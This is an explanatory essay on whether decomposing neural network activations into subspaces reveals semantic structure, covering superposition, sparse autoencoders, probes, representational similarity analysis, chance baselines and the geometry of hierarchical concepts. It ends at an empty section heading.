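# Whether decomposing neural network activations into subspaces reveals semantic structure in their geometry

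## What activations, subspaces and geometry are

A neural network takes in text or an image as numbers, multiplies and adds them layer after layer, and produces a prediction. Training adjusts the multipliers until the predictions are good. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for a given input. A list of 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Activations therefore have a geometry, in which points can lie close together or form a line or a ring, and arrows can point the same way. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, try to divide this space into parts and match the parts with meanings. It is a separate question, and harder to settle, whether the arrangement of the parts also follows the relations among the meanings, for example whether "dog" lies nearer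 to "cat" than to "inflation" because dogs are more like cats.

### From a token to an activation

Most of this research concerns language models built on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current chatbots. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic step by step. Each token picks out one row of an embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector for every entry in the vocabulary. That row is the starting activation x at the token's position. Every layer then makes two additions:

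x′ = x + Attn(x and the activations at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + FFN(x′)

The attention block, Attn, assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, multiplies their activations by learned matrices and takes the weighted sum of the results. This lets the activation at "balls" in "two orange balls" hold a colour and a number, although the embedding of "balls" holds neither. The feed-forward block, FFN, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (the "neurons"), and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer an unembedding matrix turns the final activation into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

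Each layer only adds to the activation, so the activation after any layer equals the starting vector plus the sum of all updates so far, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name residual stream for this running sum and described it as the channel through which all layers communicate. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head (one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention block) often handles only 64 or 128. Heads can therefore use separate regions of the space without disturbing one another, and what a head adds stays there until a later layer removes it. Space is still scarce, because Elhage, Nanda and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier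 layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

People look for meaning in directions and subspaces of the residual stream rather than in individual coordinates because, in theory, the coordinates are arbitrary. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. In practice the coordinates are somewhat special, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes to Adam, a common training algorithm.

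### Directions, subspaces, angles and distances

In a tiny hypothetical network, each activation is three numbers, where the first two encode colour and the third encodes a count. In the colour plane, red is at (1, 0), orange at (0.8, 0.6) and green at (−0.6, 0.8), roughly as on a colour wheel. The activation for "two orange balls" is then (0.8, 0.6, 2).

A direction is a vector of length one, such as the number direction (0, 0, 1). The projection of an activation on a direction is their dot product, which is found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. For the activation (0.8, 0.6, 2) and the number direction, this is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, the count. A subspace contains every vector that can be made by scaling and adding a few directions. For example, the colour plane contains every vector made from (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The projection of the activation onto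 that plane is the nearest point in it, (0.8, 0.6, 0). Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero. Every vector in the colour plane is orthogonal to the number direction, so one can change the count without changing the colour part.

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance are two common measures of how alike two vectors are. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. Red and orange have a cosine of 0.8 and a distance of 0.63, while red and green have a cosine of −0.6 and a distance of 1.79. So far, both measures match what people would say about the colours, that red is more like orange than like green.

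The answer depends heavily on which part of the activations one measures. The full activations for "two red balls" and "two green balls" have a cosine of 0.68 because both contain the same count. The contrast appears only in the colour plane, which is one reason to decompose activations before interpreting their angles.

The axes in real networks aren't labelled, but some small subspaces have an identifiable function. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 study of two language models, found that layers write into low-dimensional subspaces that later layers read from, including a three-dimensional one in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

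### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

The toy network fits the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes each concept as a direction and combines concepts by addition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) splits the hypothesis into two properties. Decomposability means that we can describe activations in terms of features, each of which we can understand without reference to the others. Linearity means that each feature has its own direction, so that features with values x₁, x₂, … and directions W₁, W₂, … produce the activation x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The features can be very complicated functions of the text, because only the step from features to activation has to be linear.

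*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. It criticizes how loosely people use the phrase. The strong version, that all features are directions, already has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. The survey recommends stating the model, layer, feature and data each time. A network trained on the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers using a linear formula could read off whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when they instead read off whether the piece belonged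 to the player or the opponent.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions, and there are surely more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all orthogonal. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent from about 80% of inputs), it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so a feature at full strength also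 registers as each of its two neighbours at about a third of full strength, and a nonlinear step has to filter that out.

Spaces with more dimensions can hold far more features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most k of m features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store all m and to recover each one, to within a fixed error, with a single dot product. For a fixed k, the number of features that can be stored therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also proved that the number of dimensions needed is almost as high, at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k). Classical results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals, require only about k log(m/k) dimensions, but the recovery method must be nonlinear.

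### Sparse autoencoders, patching and steering

If activations really are sums of a few directions out of a very large set, one can try to learn the set from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder does this. In the notation of Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, training looks for the matrices W and D that minimise

‖x − zD‖² + λR(z), where z = ReLU(xW).

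The encoder W turns the activation x into a long list z of feature strengths, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Each row of the decoder D is a direction of length one for one feature, and zD is the rebuilt activation, so the first term measures the reconstruction error. R(z) penalises having many active features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the reconstruction error. A common variant instead keeps only the largest entries of z. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) used it in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* to train dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, with 32 to 128 active at a time.

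Patching, unlike the methods above, intervenes in the network's computation. The experimenter replaces an activation, or its component in one subspace, with the corresponding value from another input and observes the output. Suppose the base input, "two orange balls", has activation (0.8, 0.6, 2), and the source input, "five green balls", has activation (−0.6, 0.8, 5). Replacing only the base's component in the colour plane with the source's gives (−0.6, 0.8, 2). If the network then behaves as though the text had mentioned two green balls, the plane carries the colour information that later layers use. For a subspace at any angle to the coordinate axes, Lee and colleagues give the general form Rᵀ[(I − Π)Rh_base + ΠRh_source]. Here R rotates the space so that the subspace lines up with some of the coordinates, Π keeps those coordinates and sets the others to zero, and Rᵀ rotates everything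 back.

Steering moves an activation to a value the experimenter chooses, which may or may not come from another input. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) measures a concept in an activation h as α = (h − b)·v, where v is the concept's direction and b is a constant offset. It sets the concept to a new value α′ by computing h + (α′ − α)v. Researchers usually find v by averaging the activations for, say, several true statements and subtracting the average for similar false ones, as *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, explains. They can also steer towards a point, for instance from the average activation for Wednesday to the one for Thursday.

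### Four claims in one question

The question whether decomposition "reveals semantic structure in the geometry" runs together four claims.

1. Activations split into parts in a way that is not arbitrary.
2. People can interpret the parts.
3. Angles, distances or shapes among the parts, or within them, track relations between meanings.
4. The network's computation depends on that geometry.

There are infinitely many ways to decompose a space, so a decomposition is only interesting if something singles it out. Peng and colleagues prove that if every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a well-spread dictionary, and the combinations vary richly enough, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity fits. Under the same conditions, any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many directions at once. Whether real activations meet these conditions is an empirical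 question. In two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, about 70% of the directions in 4,096-feature autoencoders had a close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on different texts shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which picks orthogonal directions of greatest variance. However, earlier studies found that autoencoders differing only in their random starting point learn different features. The directions look less arbitrary than sceptics feared, but a good share of any one dictionary may still depend on the details of its training.

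Learning a dictionary does not guarantee that its features will be interpretable. One feature in a 4,096-feature autoencoder responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and questions about the Transformers franchise. A direction like this responds to a somewhat consistent set of inputs, but it hardly represents a concept.

The colour example shows that geometry can mislead even when the parts are well defined and perfectly interpretable. If we apply the map (x, y) → (x + 2y, 0.5y) to the colour plane and leave the count unchanged, red stays at (1, 0), orange moves to (2, 0.3) and green moves to (1, 0.4). The plane still holds the colour and the line the count, and a linear formula still recovers both exactly. If the next layer begins by undoing the map, the outputs also stay the same. But red is now 0.40 from green and 1.04 from orange, so anyone measuring distances would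 conclude that red is more similar to green. Orange still has a higher cosine similarity to red than green does, but the two values are now nearly equal, at 0.99 and 0.93.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that invertible linear maps preserve subspaces, their dimensions and their intersections, but not angles or lengths. The usual formulations of the hypothesis don't require a way to measure angles, which becomes necessary only when someone reports a cosine as evidence. In standard attention, the network computes its attention weights from query and key vectors. Applying any invertible linear map to the queries and a compensating map to the keys leaves the network's function unchanged, so the angle between two query vectors is not a fact about the model. The residual stream is more constrained, because the normalisation before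 each block divides an activation by its overall size. Stretching the space would disturb that step, but a rotation, which preserves all angles and distances, would not. Angles in the residual stream are therefore definite, though not necessarily meaningful.

A construction by Garg and colleagues shows how little the need to read features constrains the angles between them. It starts with nearly orthogonal feature directions and adds the same large vector to each. If the shared vector is three times as long as the originals, any two features have a cosine of about 0.9, so "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "inflation", yet suitably chosen readout vectors still recover each feature accurately. This requires long vectors. If the feature and readout vectors must all have length one and the error shrinks towards zero, all features approach right angles to one another. "Cat" is then as orthogonal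 to "dog" as to "inflation", so the cosines again carry no semantic information. If a real network does put related features closer together, something other than the need to read them must be responsible, and the closeness has to exceed a chance baseline, the score that random vectors or shuffled labels would get.

Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it. A successful linear readout shows that an activation contains the information, but only an intervention can show that later layers rely on it. Even a successful intervention may not establish the fourth claim. In the stretched colour example, patching the plane would change the colour in the output every time, although nothing downstream depends on red lying near green. Testing the geometry itself requires moving activations along the supposed shape and checking that the output changes correspondingly. Goodfire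 ran experiments of this kind in 2026 and found that the geometry of activations closely matched the geometry of behaviour in its tasks, but granted that the two "need not align at all".

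## How to test a geometry against semantic categories

To show that a geometry follows meaning, a researcher needs categories chosen without looking at the network, a score for how well the geometry matches them, and the score the same procedure would give if the geometry were unrelated to the categories. That chance score can be surprisingly high with a handful of words and thousands of dimensions. The running example here uses the animals dog, cat and horse and the tools hammer, saw and drill.

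### Comparing clusters with labels

One can let a clustering algorithm sort the six activations into two groups without showing it the labels, and then compare the groups with the categories. The Rand index goes through every pair of words and counts how often the two groupings agree, either because both put the pair together or because both separate it. Suppose the algorithm returns {dog, cat, saw} and {horse, hammer, drill}. It agrees with the categories on 7 of the 15 pairs, or 0.47. That looks halfway decent until one works out that a random split into two threes scores 0.52 on average. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this:

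ARI = (Rand index − expected Rand index) / (1 − expected Rand index)

A perfect match scores 1 and random splits average 0. The clustering above scores −0.11, so a single swap put it below chance. The usual correction for chance assumes that random clusterings have the same number and sizes of groups as the real one. K-means fixes only the number of groups, so the correction is approximate when k-means produces the clustering.

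A positive ARI can arise by chance. A permutation test keeps the clusters, shuffles the labels among the words and recomputes the score. The p-value is the share of all shufflings that score at least as well as the true labels. The six words, three animals and three tools, can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways, and only one of these splits matches the categories. Even a clustering that recovers both categories perfectly therefore has p = 0.1, so no result on these six words can reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

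Six animals and six tools can be split into two groups of six in 924/2 = 462 ways, so a perfect clustering has p = 1/462, about 0.002. If one animal and one tool change places, the ARI drops to 0.39. There are 36 such splits, so 37 of the 462 score at least this well, giving p = 0.08, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Searching across layers also makes a false positive more likely. Someone who clusters the twelve words at each of 32 layers and reports the best layer has up to a 7% chance (32/462) of a perfect score from unrelated labels. Picking the best layer anew within every shuffle corrects for this.

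The grouping is the only part of the geometry that affects the ARI. The ARI would be 1 whether the animals were close to the tools or far from them, and whether or not dog was closer to cat than to horse. It can therefore support a claim about categories, but not one about hierarchy or order.

### Comparing whole sets of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, measures how well the distances between activations match those a hypothesis predicts. The researcher builds a matrix of the distances between each pair of activations and a second matrix of the predicted distances. These might be 0 within a category and 1 across categories, or the number of steps between two words in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. The score is the correlation between the two matrices.

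Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend correlating the ranks of the distances, since a hypothesis seldom predicts exact values. For category hypotheses they prefer Kendall's τ_A, which compares the distances two at a time. It is the number of comparisons the hypothesis orders correctly minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the number of all comparisons. Our six words have 15 distances and therefore 105 comparisons. The two-category hypothesis predicts an order for only 54 of them (6 distances within categories times 9 across) and a tie for the rest. Its τ_A therefore can't exceed 54/105 = 0.51, even if every within-category distance is shorter than every between-category distance. A hypothesis that also predicted the finer order correctly could reach 1. Spearman's correlation is more familiar but penalizes predicted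 ties less. In Nili and colleagues' simulated data, where the true geometry was known, two crude category models had higher Spearman correlations than the true model.

The permutation test for RSA shuffles the words, which rearranges the rows and columns of the distance matrix together. Shuffling the 15 distances one by one would treat them as independent, although each word contributes to five of them. Nili and colleagues require at least 7 stimuli in principle and 20 in their software, because six stimuli have only 720 orderings. With two categories of three words, 72 orderings yield each split, so the 720 orderings produce only the same 10 splits as before.

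They also call explaining some of the variance "a very low bar" for a model, because many different models will do so. For words, sensible alternatives to a category hypothesis are matrices built from spelling, length and frequency. If "same category" fits the geometry no better than "similar length", a significant correlation is little evidence that the geometry reflects categories.

RSA also has the weakness of raw distances that the stretched colour plane illustrated. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) finds that when networks compute the same function, components irrelevant to the task can dominate the comparison and make the networks look arbitrarily different. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) similarly shows that the correlation between deep linear networks with identical behaviour varies unpredictably unless something forces a unique similarity matrix. The bias can even reverse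 the ranking of which networks are most similar. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained small networks to output two features each and found that two networks computing the same complicated kind of feature looked less like each other than like a network computing only simple ones.

A low RSA score is poor evidence that a network lacks a semantic distinction, because the distinction may occupy a small part of the activation while something else determines the distances. A high score shows that the distances match the hypothesis, but not that the network uses them. In *Fisher-IRG*, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) moved activations by comparable Euclidean distances in different directions and found substantially different effects on the predictions.

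### Reading labels with a probe

A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict a label from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. It can detect a distinction that hardly affects the overall distances between activations. However, its accuracy doesn't show how the activations are arranged, because an unrestricted probe would do equally well on the original colour plane and on the stretched one.

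Probes can also fit meaningless labels. In 2,048 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any two-way labelling of up to 2,049 points, provided the points are in general position. A probe trained on twelve words will therefore separate animals from tools perfectly, but it would separate any other two groups of those words just as well. Only accuracy on examples outside the training set is informative, and even that can mislead if the same words appear in both the training and test sets.

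*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to test whether a probe's accuracy reflects structure in the activations or the probe's own ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict one of 45 part-of-speech tags from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's extra 0.1 points are not evidence about the network, since that probe could learn almost any assignment of tags. With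 the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control's assumption that a representation holds no information about random labels. It tested a probe that works through prompts, which reached 74.48% on random tags. That result would make the probe the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The objection seems right to me for word-level labels, because an activation that identifies the word contains all that is needed to look up its tag. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe.

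Researchers now design controls to test for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, so position can't explain the whole result. The average margin was 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

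### Measuring angles between subspaces

When a decomposition yields subspaces, it is natural to compare them as wholes, using their principal angles. The first principal angle is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. Each subsequent angle is between the closest pair at right angles to those already chosen, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. If the columns of matrices A and B are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces (vectors of length one, all at right angles within each basis), the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of AᵀB, which measure how much that matrix stretches space along its main axes.

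In the three-dimensional toy network, let the columns of A span the colour plane and the columns of B be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). AᵀB then has 1 and 0.8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the principal angles are 0° and 37°. The planes share one direction and meet at 37°.

Several measures summarize the principal angles in one number. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages the squared cosines, which here gives (1 + 0.64)/2 = 0.82. The k-dimensional subspaces of a space form a Grassmann manifold, and the Grassmann distance between two of them is √(θ₁² + … + θ_k²), here 0.64 radians. Replacing each angle with its sine gives the projection or chordal distance, here 0.6. None of these measures shows how the overlap is distributed across the angles. For example, two 16-dimensional subspaces that share one direction exactly and are otherwise orthogonal have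 a mean squared cosine of 1/16, and so do two whose 16 cosines are all 0.25. *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* (2015) found that the probability of misclassification depends more on the individual angles than on their aggregate.

Principal angles also don't measure how activations are arranged within each subspace. If a network placed weekdays and months in the same plane but in unrelated arrangements, every principal angle would still be zero.

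### What random vectors and subspaces score

Suppose one vector points along the first axis of a d-dimensional space. Its cosine with a random unit vector v is v₁, the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and all axes are equivalent, so v₁² averages 1/d. v₁ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. At d = 2,048 the standard deviation is about 0.022, so a cosine of 0.1 between two vectors chosen in advance would be more than four standard deviations above the mean. The same cosine would be unremarkable as the largest found among a thousand vectors, because a thousand random vectors form about 500,000 pairs and the largest cosine among them is typically about 0.10.

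This baseline assumes that vectors spread evenly in all directions, which activations seldom do. If nearly all their variance is spread evenly across 50 of the 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation of their cosine similarities rises to 1/√50, or about 0.14. If the activations share a large common component, every pair has a high cosine similarity. It is safer to subtract the average activation and build the baseline from shuffled real activations.

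For two random k-dimensional subspaces A and B of a d-dimensional space, the squared cosines of the principal angles average k/d. We can choose the axes so that A spans the first k. Projecting a random unit vector onto A then keeps k of its d coordinates, so the squared length of the projection averages k/d. An orthonormal basis of B has k such vectors, so the k squared cosines sum to k²/d on average, which gives a mean of k/d. For two 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, this mean is 16/4,096, or about 0.004.

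The baseline must use the same summary statistic as the result. For the same pair of random subspaces, the mean of the plain cosines is about 0.05, while a formula in *Spectral Discovery of Jointly Smooth Features for Multimodal Data* (2020) gives a largest cosine of about 0.12. Comparing a mean cosine of 0.05 with a baseline of 0.004 would produce a false report of twelvefold overlap between random subspaces.

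Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) avoided this by simulation in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They looked for subspaces that Llama-3.1-8B uses in questions about weekdays, months, hours and sums, averaged the unsquared cosines between them, and did the same for 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. Around layers 16 to 20, the subspaces for the answers overlapped far more than the random ones. However, the random baseline may be too low, because their search started inside the few directions that hold at least 90% of the activations' variance. If those directions spanned 200 dimensions, random subspaces drawn from within them would have a mean squared cosine of 0.08 instead of 0.004. Random subspaces of matching size and variance also make a fair comparison for measures that don't use angles, such as a Gini coefficient of how unevenly patching effects are spread across subspaces.

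### Controls for a positive result

A score above these baselines shows that geometry and labels are related, but the link may not be meaning. Five controls help to narrow it down:

- Shuffled labels give the chance score for the actual data. Nonsense categories, made of unrelated words and put through the whole procedure, reveal whether the procedure produces the geometry by itself, as happened with one test for hierarchies.
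- An untrained network of the same design shows how much comes from the architecture and the text.
- A co-occurrence model, which records only which words appear near which others, shows how much needs no processing of context.
- A second training run from a different random start shows whether the result was an accident of the first. Since the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, one should compare distance matrices or ARI scores between the runs, not directions.
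- Held-out words, which play no part in finding the directions or subspaces, guard against fitting the geometry to the sample.

An untrained network is a harder baseline to beat than it sounds. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. A larger model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature. For the largest model studied, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores fell close to chance only when the researchers fed in fresh noise for every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector. Randomised networks evidently preserve word identity, and a feature that responds to one word is easy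 to explain correctly. The number of different tokens that activated a feature did distinguish the two. In the trained network, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in the randomised ones they stayed tied to one or a few.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tests how much co-occurrence can explain by rerunning published probing experiments with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. On thousands of held-out place names, probes on Llama-2-7B explained 88% of the variance in latitude and longitude, and probes on two sets of static vectors explained 47–57%. Probes on static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, explained 79%. Barenholtz then removed from Llama's activations the part that static word vectors could predict. That part accounted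 for a third or less of the activations' variance, but removing it lowered the probe's score from 88% to 27–39%. Removing as much variance along random directions made almost no difference.

Such a result doesn't make the geometry any less semantic, because co-occurrence itself carries information about categories. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports that words co-occur less, on average, the further apart they are in WordNet. But the control does weaken the argument that a successful probe shows the network working out something beyond word associations. Barenholtz grants that Llama's remaining advantage could reflect either richer associations or something different in kind.

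A random split of the words is an easier test than holding out whole regions, because most test places lie in countries that also appear in the training data. When Barenholtz held out one continent at a time, probes on every representation, including Llama's, predicted the coordinates less accurately than always guessing their average. A probe that had learned a general map of the world should have done better. For RSA, *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) provides resampling methods that test whether a conclusion extends to new stimuli.

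### Why a two-dimensional map is weak evidence

Many papers show activations as coloured islands in a plane. The usual tools are t-SNE and UMAP, algorithms that arrange points in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. t-SNE starts by giving each point j a weight as a neighbour of point i:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_j − x_i‖²/2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_k − x_i‖²/2σ_i²)

where σ_i sets the size of the neighbourhood and the sum runs over all points other than i. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−C/2σ_i²), which cancels. Suppose squared distances are 1 within two groups and 4 between them, so that the groups are twice as far apart as their members. Adding 1,000 gives 1,001 and 1,004, and now the groups are only 0.15% further apart than their members, but the possible plots are exactly the same. UMAP subtracts each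 point's distance to its nearest neighbour before it computes weights, so a constant added to all distances drops out there too.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. It also shows that changing the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1% can produce strikingly different plots. The example is plausible because points in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly equidistant. Better algorithms can only partly solve the problem, because *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) shows that in many cases no map with a fixed small number of dimensions can preserve the neighbourhoods.

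Biologists have argued over how much this matters in practice. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after the reduction to two dimensions. The average mismatch was above 70%, which corresponds to keeping fewer than 14 of the 30. The ranking of cell types by how close they were to one another correlated with the original ranking at 0.4 or less. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that these measures were inadequate and that the plots can preserve useful information about neighbourhoods and classes, but agreed that they don't preserve distances. Clusters in a plot may therefore be a good reason to look for categories, but the gaps between them don't show whether animals lie closer to plants than to tools. Those distances have to be measured in the original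 activations.

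## Categories and hierarchies as right angles and simplices

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) makes unusually precise predictions about how a model arranges meanings. If a language model represents "animal" and "mammal" by one vector each, the difference between the two vectors should be at right angles to the vector for "animal". The vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" should form the corners of a triangle. These predictions are more useful than the observation that related words tend to cluster, because they are specific enough to be proved wrong. Much of the dispute about them is over whether the tests that supported them could have shown them to be false.

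### The causal inner product

The claim concerns the last step of a language model, which takes the dot product of the final activation λ(x) for a text x with the unembedding vector γ(y) of each token y. The probability of token y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), so the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) are λ(x)·(γ(dog) − γ(cat)).

The output depends only on dot products between activations and token vectors. One can apply any invertible matrix A to the token vectors as long as one makes the compensating change to the activations:

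g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀) and ℓ(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x)

The new dot product ℓ(x)·g(y) equals λ(x)·γ(y) minus λ(x)·γ₀. The subtracted term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on the same construction, notes that the probabilities stay the same for any choice of A and γ₀. Changing A or γ₀ can change the angles between token vectors, so the model's predictions don't determine which angles are right.

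In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a way to choose an inner product, a generalised dot product that defines the angles between vectors. They call two concepts causally separable if either can vary without the other, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. A causal inner product puts the directions of any two causally separable concepts at right angles. They proved that, given enough such concepts, it also matches a concept's direction among the token vectors to the direction in which to push an activation to change that concept. For example, it matches the direction from "king" to "queen" to the direction in which to push an activation to make female words more likely.

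In practice they estimate A by whitening the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

This transformation subtracts the average token vector and rescales the space so that the token vectors have variance 1 in every direction. It is calculated from the token vectors alone, without any information about which concepts people can vary independently.

Whitening can change the angles between word vectors so much that they no longer reflect a category. Suppose a vocabulary of four words has the vectors dog (2, 1), cat (2, −1), hammer (−2, 1) and saw (−2, −1). Dog has a cosine of 0.6 with cat and −0.6 with hammer, so it is closer to the other animal than to the tool. The variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so whitening halves the first coordinate. Dog becomes (1, 1), cat (1, −1) and hammer (−1, 1), and dog now has a cosine of 0 with both cat and hammer. The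 effect is extreme because the example has only four words in two dimensions.

As with the stretched colour plane, whitening changed the angles, but a linear readout can still recover the category. Weights (1, 0) gave 2 for the animals and −2 for the tools before whitening, and weights (2, 0) give the same numbers afterwards. Yao and colleagues state the general rule that if A turns every activation h into Ah, changing the readout w to A⁻ᵀw leaves the result unchanged. A preserves angles only if it rotates or reflects the space and stretches it equally in all directions.

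### How the right angle follows

Park and colleagues associate each attribute with the set of tokens that have it. Mammal is subordinate to animal because every mammal token is also an animal token. A vector ℓ_animal represents "animal" if adding it to an activation makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else, including the relative probability of mammal and bird words.

Adding ℓ_animal changes the log-odds of "dog" against "eagle" by ℓ_animal·(g(dog) − g(eagle)). That change must be zero, so all animals have the same dot product with ℓ_animal. By the same reasoning, all non-animals share a dot product, which is lower. One can choose the origin so that this lower value is zero. The animals' dot product then gives a natural length to the vector, which until now was only a direction. Subtracting one concept vector from another requires such lengths.

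Now take the difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal. It has one dot product with every mammal, a lower one with every other animal, and zero with everything else. It therefore represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. Pushing an activation along ℓ_animal must not affect this contrast, and under the causal inner product a direction that leaves a contrast alone is at right angles to it. Hence

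ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

The choice of inner product matters only in the last step, which measures an angle between two concept vectors. The earlier steps use dot products between a concept vector and token vectors, and these products are the same for every A.

For example, the vectors could be animal (3, 0, 0), mammal (3, 4, 0) and bird (3, 0, 4). The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a perpendicular addition, (0, 4, 0), so mammal and animal aren't themselves perpendicular and have a cosine of 0.6. Mammal and bird have a cosine of 0.36 because they share the animal part, and their difference, (0, −4, 4), is perpendicular to animal. The theorem extends down the hierarchy, so the step from mammal to carnivore should be perpendicular to the step from animal to mammal.

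A simplex is the simplest shape with a given number of corners, such as a triangle for three or a tetrahedron for four. Park and colleagues prove that k mutually exclusive categories form a simplex if the model can give them any combination of probabilities. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, no movement along it could make fish more likely without also changing the probability of mammal relative to bird. The simplex can have unequal sides, because the result only rules out a category vector that lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the others. This is a much weaker condition than the pictures of neat triangles suggest.

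### Tests on Gemma and WordNet

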